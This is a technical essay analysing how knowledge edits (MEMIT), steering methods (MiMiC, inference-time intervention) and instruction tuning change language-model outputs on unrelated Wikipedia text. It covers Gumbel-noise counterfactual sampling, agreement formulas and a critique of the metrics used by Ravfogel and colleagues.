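*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) looks for the smallest change that makes a model's representations of one class of text, such as toxic comments, resemble those of another, such as non-toxic comments. The paper calls the first class the source and the second the target.

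If only the averages have to match, the answer is to add the difference between them, μ′ − μ, where μ is the source average and μ′ the target average. This gives a justification for ordinary steering vectors, which people had already been using. But two classes can have the same average and still differ in how their representations are spread out. MiMiC (short for "minimally modified counterfactuals") also matches the covariance, a matrix that records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The required change is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication followed by the addition of a constant:

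s(h) = W h + b

W = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2)

b = μ′ − W μ

Σ and Σ′ are the covariances of the source and target classes. This W is unrelated to the MLP's weights. If each representation were a single number, W would be the target's standard deviation divided by the source's. For example, if the source has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 5 and standard deviation 2, the map sends 2 to 5 and 3 to 7. A steering vector would add 3 to both, giving 5 and 6.

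By definition, MiMiC applies the map only to representations from the source class. Singh and colleagues approximated this in their toxicity experiments by changing a representation only if it was closer to the toxic average than to the non-toxic one. The intervention therefore depends partly on the text.

Singh and colleagues also tried the map without the check. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, rose from 22.6 to 54.0, compared with 24.2 with the check. A plain steering vector without the check raised it only to 23.65. The map without the check reduced toxicity more than any other method they compared, but they left it out of their main results because of the damage to ordinary text.

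Ravfogel and colleagues used MiMiC to steer gender. They fitted its map to short biographies of male and female professors, with the men as the source class, and applied it in layer 16 as the model generated each token. They don't describe checking a representation's class before applying the map, so it presumably acts on every token, including those in sentences unrelated to gender.

In that case we should expect considerable off-target changes. The map can be written as s(h) = μ′ + W(h − μ), so it stretches or shrinks whatever distinguishes a representation from the average male biography. A sentence about a moth differs from a professor's biography in many ways, and W can distort all of them. A steering vector would leave the differences between sentences intact within the layer.

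Some of that distortion may be mere estimation error. The researchers fitted the map to 15,000 pairs of biographies, and a representation in LLaMA3-8b has 4,096 numbers, so the covariance matrices contain millions of entries to estimate. Suppose the true covariances of the two classes were identical, in which case the ideal W would change nothing. In the simplest case, where all the numbers vary independently and by the same amount, chance differences between the two samples would still move a typical representation by about √(4,096/30,000), or 37%, of its distance from the average. For GPT2-XL, with 1,600 numbers, the figure is 23%. (This is a rough calculation, and real representations are not so simple, but it suggests that the map could alter unrelated text even if gender had no effect on covariance at all.)

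### Instruction tuning

Each training example in instruction tuning pairs a prompt x with a good response, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1))

which is low when the model gives the response a high probability. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. No key limits the update to particular subjects, and this loss has no term that preserves the model's other behaviour. Meta's LLaMA3-8b-Instruct, the version that Ravfogel and colleagues compared with LLaMA3-8b, also had training on human preferences between answers.

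Instruction tuning is a useful comparison for the narrower methods because it is meant to change the model's behaviour broadly. We therefore expect its paired strings to differ a lot from the originals. If a supposedly narrow intervention changes unrelated sentences nearly as much as instruction tuning does, it isn't narrow in practice.

It is less clear which changes from instruction tuning count as off-target. Developers don't use instruction tuning to change how a model continues half a sentence from Wikipedia. But they do want the tuned model to make fewer factual errors, so a corrected birth date in such a sentence may be an intended change.

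Training all of a model's weights can change its behaviour less than steering does. To provide a comparison for their own method, inference-time intervention, Li and colleagues trained all the weights of LLaMA-7B to give truthful answers. Training on the answers alone drastically changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text, so they alternated it with training on web text. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was then only 0.01, against 0.40 for inference-time intervention. Training on web text protected the model's other behaviour much as C₀ does in MEMIT. Inference-time intervention has no such protection beyond the choice of K and α, and MiMiC loses its protection when it acts on every token.

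### Editing and steering methods in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods mostly keep the same basic designs. *AlphaEdit* (2024) still edits keys and values, but it confines the update to the "null space" of the keys to be preserved, meaning the directions in which those keys have almost no component. By construction, the update has almost no effect on those keys, whereas MEMIT only penalises such effects. *CaseEdit* (2025) applied null-space editing to commonsense knowledge in small models, and *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) retested the method.

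People still commonly steer models by adding the difference between two averages. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with four other methods, including a linear probe and a method that, like MiMiC, uses the covariances of both classes. The covariance method worked best overall. Unlike MiMiC, it uses the covariances only to choose a direction, then adds the same vector to every representation.

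Zhang and colleagues tested mixture-of-experts models, in which a component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. An always-on vector can do additional damage in these models because it can make the router send a token about moths to different subnetworks. The researchers prevent this in the edited layer by removing the part of the vector that affects the router's scores, and they correct the routing in selected later layers as the model runs.

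## How a small change in token probabilities becomes a different sentence

An edit or a steering vector usually shifts the logits only a little. Readers notice the shift only if the model selects a different token somewhere in the text, and how much they notice depends on what the model writes next. We can calculate the chance of a switch exactly, but the text that follows it is harder to interpret.

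### The chance that both models pick the same token

At a position where both models have read the same text, the original model gives token i a probability of p_i and the intervened model gives it q_i. In the race between Geiger counters, sharing the noise means that both models use the same waiting time E_i for each token, drawn for a counter that clicks once per unit of time on average. The counter runs at rate p_i in the original model and q_i in the intervened model, so it clicks at times E_i/p_i and E_i/q_i respectively.

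Token i wins both races if its click beats every rival's click in each. For a rival j, that means E_i/p_i < E_j/p_j and E_i/q_i < E_j/q_j, which we can combine into one condition:

E_i < E_j / max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)

The right-hand side behaves like the waiting time of a counter that runs at rate max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i). So token i wins both races exactly when it wins one new race, in which it runs at rate 1 and each rival runs at the larger of its two relative rates. Its chance of winning is its share of the combined rate:

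P(both models pick i) = 1 / Σ_j max(p_j/p_i, q_j/q_i)

The sum includes token i itself, which contributes 1. Adding these chances over all tokens gives the probability that the two models produce the same token. Moulton and Jiang (2018) derived this formula in *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions* for a method of finding similar items in large collections. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024) proved it again in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* for a technique in which a small language model predicts the next tokens of a large one.

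Suppose an intervention changes the probabilities of three tokens from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The original and modified models both pick token 1 with probability 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.2), or 50%. They both pick token 2 with probability 1/(2 + 1 + 0.33), or 30%, and token 3 with probability 1/(6 + 4 + 1), or 9.1%, so they disagree 10.9% of the time. If they sampled independently, they would disagree 57% of the time.

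At least 10% of the draws must change here, however the two models share randomness, because the intervened model picks token 2 in 40% of draws and the original model picks it in only 30%. This minimum is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A coupling is a rule that pairs draws from two distributions while leaving each distribution unchanged, and the best coupling achieves this minimum.

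With Gumbel noise, the disagreement rate is 0.9 percentage points above the floor because some draws switch to or from token 3, even though its probability didn't change. In 0.9% of draws, token 3 replaces token 1, which has become less likely. In another 0.9%, token 2, which has become more likely, replaces token 3. Together, these switches move 0.9 percentage points of probability from token 1 to token 2, but they produce disagreements in 1.8% of draws. Switching directly from token 1 to token 2 would produce them in only 0.9%.

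The detours can add only a limited amount of disagreement. If D is the total variation distance, the two models disagree at least D of the time, and Daliri and colleagues show that they disagree at most 2D/(1 + D) of the time. This upper limit is never more than twice D, and in the example it is 18.2%. Some distributions reach it. If one model gives three tokens probabilities of ½, ½ and 0 and the other gives them ½, 0 and ½, then D is ½ and the models disagree two thirds of the time.

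Agreement seems to be higher with real next-token probabilities. Daliri and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs of tokens from two Gemma models, with 27 billion and 2 billion parameters, at each of 32 positions in a response, and agreement was often close to the maximum possible. The disagreement rate at a single position is therefore a fairly direct measure of how far the intervention moved the probabilities.

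It is also a sensitive measure. In the earlier example where the second logit rose by 0.2, the intervention was barely distinguishable from no intervention with separate draws. With shared noise, the original and intervened models disagree 3.9% of the time and two identical copies never disagree, so a hundred pairs would include at least one switch 98% of the time. Shared noise saves fewer samples when comparing accuracy instead of individual tokens, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues still needed up to 75% fewer samples on standard benchmarks.

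### From one token to twenty-five

If the disagreement rate is d at every position, the two texts are still identical after n tokens with probability (1 − d)^n. Ravfogel and colleagues generated continuations of up to 25 tokens, for which the formula gives:

| Disagreement rate per token | Chance that all 25 tokens match | Average number of tokens before the first switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 22.0 |
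| 5% | 28% | 13.7 |
| 10.9% | 6% | 7.7 |

An intervention that moves only 5% of the probability at each step changes nearly three quarters of these short texts. Length matters as much as the intervention. At a rate of 1%, most 25-token texts stay the same, but only 8% of 250-token texts would. A statement such as "the edit changed 30% of the texts" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the texts were.

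A constant rate is a simplification. Halfway through a long surname, the next token is nearly certain, and a small intervention can hardly change it. At the start of a clause, many continuations are open, so the same intervention can switch the token much more easily.

Rates also differ between texts, which matters more for interpreting the results. If an edit has no effect on half of the texts and causes a 10% disagreement rate in the rest, the average rate is 5%, but 54% of the texts survive, rather than the 28% in the table. We expected roughly this pattern from MEMIT, while the survival rate for steering should be closer to the table's. The full distribution of distances can distinguish these cases even when their average rates are the same.

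### After the first switch

Until the first switch, both models condition on the same text, so any difference between their probabilities comes from the intervention. After that, they condition on different texts. If the original continues "The moth is found in" and the paired string continues "The moth is a", the likely next words would barely overlap even without the intervention.

The agreement formula still holds at these later positions, but most of the gap between p and q now comes from the difference in context. That fits the finding in *LLM-42* that repeated runs of one unchanged model agree for almost no tokens after their first mismatch.

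The replayed noise doesn't help much, because the sampler matches it to the new text by position, not meaning. Suppose the original is "She studied in Vienna" and the new text begins "She later studied in". The noise that helped select "Vienna" is now used to select "in", the fourth word of the new text. The sampler then chooses the city using the noise for the fifth position, and the extra word shifts everything after it in the same way.

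The two strings can stay aligned a little longer if the new token takes up the same space as the old one. In one pair that Ravfogel and colleagues print, from the MEMIT edit about koalas, the original places a moth in "south-eastern Mexico and northern Central America", and the paired string places it in "south-eastern Switzerland and northern Italy". The words "and northern" stayed the same, probably because the same kind of word fit at those positions in both sentences. After "Italy" the two texts have little in common.

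Replaying noise by position can also carry a word into a text where it doesn't particularly belong. Suppose the original text contains a word to which the model gave only one chance in 1,000. That word needed unusually high noise to win. If the diverged text also gives it one chance in 1,000 at the same position, and the two contexts otherwise favour quite different words, then the agreement formula gives a joint probability of about 1 in 2,000. Dividing by the 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing the word in the original, we find that it reappears about half the time. (The paired strings as a whole still have the right distribution, because such words are rarely in the original to begin with.)

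The same problem arises in research on sequences of medical decisions. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally et al., 2024) uses Gumbel noise to simulate how a recorded sequence would have gone under other actions, in models where each action leads to a random next state. As the simulated path moves away from the recorded one, the noise recovered from the record may stop having any effect. The result is then an ordinary new sample under the new actions. It still answers Pearl's interventional question of what happens under those actions, but no longer the counterfactual question of what would have happened to this particular patient.

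Kazemi and colleagues show that the record loses all influence on an alternative path at a given step exactly when no next state is possible on both paths. The record contains no information about the noise of a state that could not have followed, just as a text contains none about a token that top-k discarded. In their simulated epidemic, one person out of ten is infected at the start and the recorded policy does nothing. If any alternative is allowed, the best one is to vaccinate that person immediately, which stops the epidemic and makes the rest of the record irrelevant to the outcome. They therefore restrict the search to alternatives that stay within a chosen number of steps of a state that the record still influences.

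In a language model, replayed noise loses only part of its advantage over fresh noise, because the softmax gives every token some probability in every context. Top-k and nucleus sampling are exceptions because they exclude some tokens. If the tokens permitted at some position of the original text are all different from those permitted at the same position of the new one, the replayed noise is no better than fresh noise.

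The distance between two complete strings therefore mixes the direct effect of the intervention with the consequences of the first changed token. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute the large differences in meaning to small changes in token choice that accumulate as the model writes. Someone who uses the edited model gets the whole altered sentence, but the differences after the first changed token don't show that the intervention disturbed how the model treats each later word.

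An additional text could separate the effect of the first switched token from the intervention's later effects. One could force the original model to make the same first switch as the intervened model, then let it continue with its own weights and the same noise. The distance between this text and the original text would measure the effect of the switch alone, and its distance from the paired string would measure what the intervention adds afterwards. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* already runs an unchanged model this way after replacing a token, so the experiment could mostly reuse existing methods.

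### Scoring the difference between two strings

The preprint by Ravfogel and colleagues compared the paired strings by normalized edit distance. The published version uses the longest shared prefix and embedding similarity instead. These measures can rank the same changes quite differently.

The **longest shared prefix** is the number of tokens the two strings share before they first differ, divided by the length of the original. A higher score means less change.

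**Normalized edit distance** is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, divided by length. McNichols and colleagues count character edits, divide by the length of the longer string, and subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity. Counting word or token edits instead gives different numbers.

**Embedding similarity** uses another neural network, called an encoder, to turn each string into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors: a·b / (|a| |b|). It is 1 if they point in the same direction. Ravfogel and colleagues used the encoder E5-base.

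Suppose the original text is "The small museum in the village first opened in 1931", and treat each word as a token. Here are some texts that an intervened model might write instead:

| Paired string | Shared prefix | Edit distance in words |
|---|---|---|
| The **little** museum in the village first opened in 1931 | 10% | 10% |
| The small museum in the village first opened in **1831** | 90% | 10% |
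| The **little museum is run by volunteers and costs nothing** | 10% | 80% |

The shared prefix makes a harmless synonym look like a severe change and a wrong date look like a slight one. Edit distance in words is the same for both. Edit distance in characters also makes the synonym look worse, since replacing "small" with "little" takes five edits out of 53 characters (9%), while the wrong century takes one out of 52 (2%). An encoder would probably put both strings very close to the original, because they have the same subject and nearly all the same words.

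The last string also begins with a harmless synonym, but the model then wrote about something else. Nothing in the string contradicts the original, but it has by far the largest edit distance. Most of that distance comes from the text after the synonym, and it may have little to do with how strong the intervention was.

The shared prefix has an advantage over the other scores for measuring the intervention itself, because it depends only on the part of the text where both models have the same preceding text. Changes that follow from the switch can't affect it. It can also be converted into a disagreement rate per token. For example, if half of the pairs still match after 12 tokens, a constant rate would be about 5.6%. However, the shared prefix doesn't measure anything after the switch, including whether the sentence recovers.

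Including the shared prompt in the score understates how much the output changed. With a five-word prompt and 25 generated tokens, at least a sixth of every pair will be identical, whatever the intervention did. Edit distance is also hard to read as a percentage, because even unrelated English sentences usually score well below 100%. They share words like "the" and "of", and even more of their letters.

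Embedding similarity doesn't penalise synonyms or changes in word order, so it is better at recognising a paraphrase. But its scale depends on the encoder. A similarity of 0.85 might mean that two sentences are close in meaning, or the encoder might give that score to any two sentences in the style of Wikipedia. To interpret the score, one needs to know the typical scores for pairs of unrelated sentences and for two independent continuations of the same prompt. None of these scores measures factual accuracy, so someone still has to read the pairs to find out whether a change matters.

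### Comparing the models token by token

We can avoid counting later differences caused by the first switch by keeping the text fixed. We run the intervened model on the original text and, at each position, compute which token it would produce with the noise for that position. We count the positions where this token differs from the original, but always continue with the original token. Both models then have the same context at each position, so every difference comes from the intervention or from rounding.

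*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses a comparison of this kind to check whether a company that sells access to a model is running the one it advertises. The company generates text from a known random seed. The checker feeds the finished text to a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, adds the same Gumbel noise, and compares the resulting tokens with the company's. When the company is honest, more than 98% of them match. The checker can detect a copy with weights compressed to 4-bit numbers almost perfectly within 300 tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, it can detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of the promised 1.0 within a few thousand tokens.

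The remaining mismatches suggest that paired strings can differ even without an intervention. If rounding alone changed 2% of tokens, about 40% of 25-token texts would contain at least one changed token. Ravfogel and colleagues ran their models with 32-bit numbers, so rounding should have changed far fewer of their tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues also measure how large each disagreement is. They take the highest total (logit plus noise) that the trusted copy gives any token and subtract the total it gives the token in the text. The result is zero if the tokens match, small if the two totals were close, and large if the copy was very unlikely to pick the token in the text. The same score could separate interventions that change a few near-ties from those that overturn choices where the model gave one token a much higher probability than the rest.

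The method needs no second text, and processing a finished text is typically three to five times faster than generating one. It also gives 25 comparisons for a 25-token text, whereas a pair of strings has only one first switch.

For an intervention on a known text, we don't need to draw the noise. Hindsight sampling keeps an observed token with probability 1/(1 + c), where c depends on how much the other tokens' probabilities rose relative to its own. When the probabilities go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, an observed token 1 switches 17% of the time, token 2 never switches, and token 3 switches 9% of the time. Weighted by how often each token occurs in the original text, these average to the 10.9% from before. Adding the switching probabilities along a text gives the expected number of disagreements, and multiplying the probabilities of keeping each token gives the exact chance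 that the paired string is identical to the text.

The first disagreement is also where the paired strings would split, since the models have received the same text up to that point. A researcher who only needs the longest shared prefix can therefore find it without generating any counterfactual text.

The drawback is that the intervened model doesn't generate its own text. We learn that it would have replaced the ninth word, but not what it would have written next, so we can't check the continuation for errors. A switch from "small" to "little" counts the same as a switch from 1931 to 1831.

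Scoring the model on the original text can also hide the effects of an intervention. If the text mentions Paris several times, the first mention may lead an edited model to predict "Paris" again even though the edit replaced Paris with Rome. Some damage appears only when the model generates its own text. A steered model might become slightly more likely to repeat a phrase, and each repetition might make the next more likely until the model writes nothing else. In a token-by-token comparison on the original text, the same change would appear as a few scattered disagreements.

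## Results on unrelated Wikipedia text

Ravfogel and colleagues tested six intervened models on random Wikipedia sentences, and all six changed at least some of them. The two MEMIT edits changed them least, but the method itself may not be the reason, because the interventions were applied to different models at unmatched strengths, and some had much broader targets than others.

### The experiment

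| Intervened model | Original model | Intended change |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT-Louvre | GPT2-XL | The Louvre is in Rome, not Paris |
| MEMIT-Koalas | GPT2-XL | Koalas live in New Zealand, not Australia |
| Steering-Gender | GPT2-XL | Representations of men's biographies resemble those of women's |
| Steering-Gender | LLaMA3-8b | The same |
| Steering-Honest | A version of LLaMA3-8b | More truthful answers |
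| LLaMA3-Instruct | LLaMA3-8b | Following instructions |

The gender steering uses MiMiC's map, and the honesty steering uses inference-time intervention.

For each row, the researchers prompted the original model with the first five words (e.g. "It was also included on") of 500 randomly chosen sentences from English Wikipedia, and it continued each prompt for up to 25 tokens. They then used hindsight sampling to generate one paired string per text, for 3,000 pairs in all.

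The original model wrote every continuation, so the recovered noise doesn't reflect a mismatch between model and author, as it can with a pupil's essay. The researchers sampled from the full distribution, without top-k or nucleus sampling, which avoids the exaggerated changes that a cutoff can cause. But the texts are a little stranger than those most users see, because very unlikely tokens are never ruled out.

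One paired string for each of the 500 texts is enough to estimate the share of texts that an intervention changes. If the true share is 20%, the estimate will usually be within four percentage points of it. But a text that didn't change might have changed with a different draw of the noise, so one string can't establish that the intervention leaves a particular text unaffected.

### The published distances

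The published version scores each pair by character-level normalized edit distance, while the November 2024 preprint used the longest shared prefix and embedding similarity. Ravfogel and colleagues report a distance of 10 to 15% for the two MEMIT edits and call MEMIT the most precise of the interventions. They show the results for the other four models only in a chart, where the distributions lie higher than for MEMIT.

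Even the lowest of these distances is evidence that the edits affected text they were not meant to affect. Rounding errors alone should rarely have changed a text, and almost none of the 500 sentences can have had anything to do with the Louvre or koalas. The problems with comparing the methods do not affect this conclusion.

A distance doesn't tell us whether the new text is worse. The researchers print five pairs for LLaMA3-Instruct, which make this clear:

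| Prompt | Original model | Instruct version |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed Hosny (born 18 June | An Egyptian weightlifter | An Egyptian squash player |
| Naarda plenirena is a species | A moth found in southern Sri Lanka | A snout moth, with a note on who described it |
| Richard Joseph Grosh (born October | Born on the 28th, a director of the US Securities and Exchange Commission | Born on the 24th, an American politician |
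| It was also included on | A limited-edition vinyl record | The band's first live album |
| Conchiolins (sometimes referred to as | "Peyote", with a description of tubercles | "Eggshell" proteins |

By the researchers' account, the first change corrects an error, and the second replaces one set of true statements with another. In the third, both models are wrong, since Grosh was an academic, but they are wrong in different ways. They describe the last two as subtler shifts in what the model tends to write. That seems right for the record and the live album. It seems generous for the conchiolins, which turn from parts of a cactus into proteins. (They are in fact proteins, though from the shells of molluscs.)

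All five pairs, including the correction, count as large distances, and they diverge at the first or second word after the prompt. The researchers chose these examples, so they may not be typical, but they show that the two models can diverge after very little shared text.

In this comparison, LLaMA3-Instruct continued half-sentences from Wikipedia, although its developers trained it to answer requests in a chat format. The pairs show how that training changed plain text continuation, which few users of the Instruct version ask for.

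### The preprint's figures

The interventions rank in much the same order on the preprint's scores. The last two columns of this table give the per-token rate of disagreement between the two models implied by the shared prefix, assuming that the rate is constant and the scores are averages.

| | Shared prefix | Embedding similarity | Disagreement per token if the score leaves out the prompt | Disagreement per token if it includes the prompt |
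|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | About 50% | 0.976 and 0.986 | 6% | 9% |
| Steering | About 30% | 0.863 to 0.873 | 11% | 23% |
| Instruction tuning | 24% | 0.863 to 0.873 | 14% | 41% |

The comparison between steering and instruction tuning depends on whether the shared prefix includes the five-word prompt. If it doesn't, both methods disturb the model by similar amounts. If it does, then assuming the prompt takes up six tokens, most of instruction tuning's 24% shared prefix is the prompt, and the two models' outputs diverge almost immediately after it. The five printed pairs fit the second reading better, because they share hardly anything beyond the prompt, whose five words make up about a fifth of a text of this length.

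The embedding similarities are harder to interpret. Three different interventions, on two models, all scored within 0.01 of each other. They may change meaning by the same amount, or the encoder may give about 0.87 to almost any two continuations of the same Wikipedia prompt. In the second case, all of these models are at the lowest value the score takes in practice, so it can't distinguish them. Scoring pairs of independent continuations would show which explanation is right.

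The preprint's numbers are not directly comparable with the published ones because the metrics differ. Only the edit distance accounts for text that matches after the first difference, and more change raises the edit distance but lowers the prefix score.

We can still convert roughly between shared prefix and edit distance if we assume that two texts are unrelated after they split, and that unrelated English text has an edit distance of about 75%. A shared prefix of 50% then corresponds to an edit distance of about 37%. The published figure for MEMIT is less than half that. An edit distance of 10 to 15% corresponds to a shared prefix of 80 to 87%, compared with 50% in the preprint.

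The choice of score alone can't explain a gap that wide, unless many of the texts converged again after diverging. A likely cause is the error in the preprint's noise rule, which has the largest effect on small interventions such as a single edit. If the experiments used the rule as printed, the preprint's figures exaggerate the off-target changes from MEMIT more than those from instruction tuning. The published distances are more reliable than the preprint's.

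### Rare, large changes and constant ones

An average distance of 12% could mean that an intervention changes about an eighth of every text, or that it leaves five in six texts unchanged and rewrites the rest. The two cases require different precautions, and the average distance alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

In the appendix's random sample of pairs from every model, the MEMIT edits look like the second case. Each edit left four of the five displayed texts unchanged and rewrote the other, while steering altered all five of its texts. The koala edit rewrote the text about the moth that moved from Mexico to Switzerland, which has no obvious connection to Australian wildlife.

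This is the pattern that we expected, since a MEMIT edit depends on overlapping keys and steering acts on every token.

Five pairs per model make it plausible that steering alters unrelated text more often than the two edits do, but they are too few to show how much more often. The two edits together left eight of ten texts unchanged, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Steering altered all five of its texts, which is compatible with it leaving nearly half of all texts unchanged.

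The published distance of 10 to 15% may or may not agree with them. The chart marks the median of each distribution, so the natural reading is that the figure is a median. But if most texts had survived intact, the median would be zero. A median of 10 to 15% means that at least half of the texts changed, most of them only slightly. In that case, a random sample would leave eight or more texts out of ten untouched at most 5.5% of the time. (The true chance may be higher if both edits were shown on the same prompts, since their results would then be related.)

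If the figure is an average, the results are consistent. Rewriting one text in five at a distance of 60 or 70%, and leaving the rest unchanged, gives an average distance of 12 to 14%. The preprint's embedding similarities also fit this reading. If an untouched text scores 1 and a rewritten one scores about 0.87, then averages of 0.976 and 0.986 mean that the edits rewrote between 11 and 18% of texts.

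MEMIT's changes seem to be rare and large, though the preprint's shared prefix is evidence against this. Reporting the share of pairs that are exactly identical would settle the question, and anyone who has the 500 pairs can compute it quickly.

In practice, rare changes are easy to miss. If an edit rewrites a fifth of texts, someone who checks five will see nothing wrong a third of the time. If it rewrites only one in fifty, they would need to check about 150 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one change. A constant disturbance shows up in the first few texts. It is also easier to describe to users because it affects all of them to some extent, whereas a rare change leaves most prompts unaffected but badly misleads the users whose prompts trigger it.

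### Is MEMIT more precise than steering?

MEMIT was tested only on GPT2-XL, while honesty steering and instruction tuning were tested only on the LLaMA3 family, so gender steering is the only other intervention that can be compared with MEMIT on the same model. On GPT2-XL, a single MEMIT edit disturbed Wikipedia text less than gender steering did. This result holds on the published distances and on both of the preprint's scores, and it is the most robust part of the ranking.

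The choice of model probably doesn't explain MEMIT's lead over the LLaMA3 rows either. A model's predictions are easier to disturb when they are spread across several tokens. Raising a token's logit by 0.2 adds about five percentage points to its probability if it and one other token each start at 50%, but only about one point if it starts at 5% and the other at 95%. GPT2-XL is the weaker model, so its predictions should be more spread out, which should have made MEMIT's edits look worse. Gender steering, the only method run on both models, also got nearly the same embedding similarity on each, though that score may be weak evidence.

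But gender steering isn't representative of steering in general. Most people who steer a model add a fixed vector. In Singh and colleagues' tests, this did far less damage to Wikipedia text than MiMiC's map without its class check, the form that Ravfogel and colleagues apparently used. The GPT2-XL comparison doesn't show that editing beats steering, because it compares a carefully protected edit with an unusually disruptive form of steering.

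Any intervention can be made weaker, but it then achieves less of its purpose. The honesty vector, for instance, has an adjustable multiplier, and for small shifts, halving it should roughly halve the rate at which tokens switch. On the more favourable reading of the preprint's figures, that would take steering from 11% per token to about 6%, level with MEMIT, but the steered model might no longer be noticeably more truthful. A fair comparison would set each intervention to achieve the same share of its goal and then compare the off-target changes, or plot off-target changes against progress towards the goal over a range of strengths. Ravfogel and colleagues ran each intervention at a single setting and didn't match them in this way. There may be no natural way to equate changing one museum's location in a model with making a model more honest, in which case the plot is the best available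 comparison.

Each MEMIT model held one changed fact, although MEMIT is designed to write thousands at once. If the disturbances from different edits are independent, they add up like steps in random directions, so a hundred edits would disturb ordinary text about ten times as much as one. A model that switches 1% of its tokens after one edit might then switch nearly 10% after a hundred, close to the rate for steering. This is a rough estimate, and MEMIT's joint fit may do somewhat better or worse. A 2024 paper by Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, which Ravfogel and colleagues cite in discussing side effects, found that editing at scale leads to "gradual and catastrophic forgetting". The 10 to 15% result is for a single edit, so it doesn't measure the side effects of keeping a model's knowledge up to date.

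Ravfogel and colleagues treat Wikipedia text as unrelated to the interventions on the grounds that a model prompted with the start of a Wikipedia sentence is unlikely to write about any of their targets. This is plainly true for the Louvre and koalas but doubtful for gender, because much of Wikipedia is about people. Two of the five printed prompts begin biographies, and if gender steering changes "he" to "she" in such a text, it has had its intended effect. The honesty vector is meant to make the model state fewer falsehoods, and encyclopedia sentences consist almost entirely of factual claims. If steering replaces an invented birthplace with the real one, it seems wrong to call that a side effect.

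So some of the distance for gender and honesty is on target, and the researchers' scores don't measure how much. The breadth of the target favors MEMIT regardless of how well it works. The choice of Wikipedia also favors MEMIT, which uses Wikipedia text to protect existing knowledge. One could separate out the gender changes by dropping every prompt about a person and measuring how far the distances fall. Separating out the honesty changes would require checking the facts in each pair.

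The published chart has six rows, one for each intervened model. Control rows would have made it much easier to read. A row for the unchanged model, run through the whole procedure, would show how much distance comes from rounding. A row for two independent continuations of the same prompt would show the distance between texts with nothing in common beyond the prompt. Without the second control, we can't say whether the steered texts resemble the originals more than a fresh sample would.

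The third comparison would be a random change of the same size: for steering, a vector of the same length in a random direction, and for MEMIT, a random matrix of the same size and rank. If a random vector changes as many texts as the gender map, the damage comes from the size of the change, and a better-chosen direction of the same length wouldn't help. If it changes far fewer, the damage comes from how the later layers use that particular direction. Li and colleagues' test of a random direction suggests the second explanation for truthfulness. Nobody reports the same test with paired strings, so we don't know whether the result would hold for whole sentences or for gender.

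### The honesty-steered model and its original

The meaning of the honesty-steered model's distance depends on which model wrote the original texts, and the main text doesn't make this clear. The released steered model derives from LLaMA3-8b-Instruct, and Ravfogel and colleagues define the original as the model before the intervention, which would make it the Instruct version. But they name only GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b when describing the experiment, which would make it the base model.

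The preprint's figures weakly suggest that the Instruct model wrote the originals in the honesty pairs. If the base model had written them, the pairs would contain all the changes from instruction tuning as well as those from steering, so they should share no more of their text than the instruction-tuning pairs, which share 24%. They share about 30%. However, the difference is only six percentage points, and the steering could have happened to cancel some of the effects of the tuning.

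The rows can't be ranked cleanly in either case. If the originals came from the base model, the honesty row combines the effects of instruction tuning and steering. If they came from the Instruct version, the distance reflects steering alone, but the original model differs from the one in the gender and instruction-tuning rows. Chat training tends to make a model's next-token predictions more confident, which would make its texts less likely to change and the honesty vector look better in the comparison.

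Gender steering and instruction tuning are therefore the only two interventions on LLaMA3-8b that we can compare directly. A narrow intervention should change the text far less than instruction tuning does. In the preprint, gender steering changed it only slightly less as measured by shared prefix, though the encoder could not detect a shift in meaning from the original. The old noise rule may have exaggerated both effects, and some of the changes to biographies were intended. Even so, gender steering targets one attribute of people but rewrote sentences about as freely as retraining the whole model did, which makes it hard to call surgical.

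Ravfogel and colleagues conclude that common intervention techniques have "considerable undesired side effects". That is a fair description of the gender map, but whether it fits a single MEMIT edit depends on the reader's purpose. A chatbot's owner might well accept an edit that leaves most unrelated answers exactly the same, since nearly all answers change when the same question is asked twice. Someone who edits a model to study it, and assumes that nothing else has changed, has more reason to worry about side effects like the one involving the moth in Switzerland.

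## Results on text about the edited fact or the steered concept

An ideal intervention would have left the Wikipedia sentences unchanged, but it should change text about the Louvre or a man's career. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the Louvre edit and gender steering on such text. Both made the intended change in a little over half of the texts, and other details changed with it.

### The Louvre edit

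The researchers took 75 sentences that name both Paris and the Louvre and used the edited GPT2-XL to generate a paired string for each. In the published version, 54.6% of the paired strings place the Louvre in Rome and 45.4% still place it in Paris. The preprint gives 60% and 40%.

With 75 sentences, the true share for Rome could be between about 43 and 65%. The two versions differ by about four sentences, which could easily be chance. But the difference is in the direction we would expect from correcting the noise rule, because the preprint's rule makes tokens switch too readily.

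The edit caused the changes from Paris to Rome, because an unchanged model would have reproduced all 75 sentences with Paris in them. The reason so many sentences kept Paris is less clear. The edit may be weak, but the test also makes it look weaker than it is.

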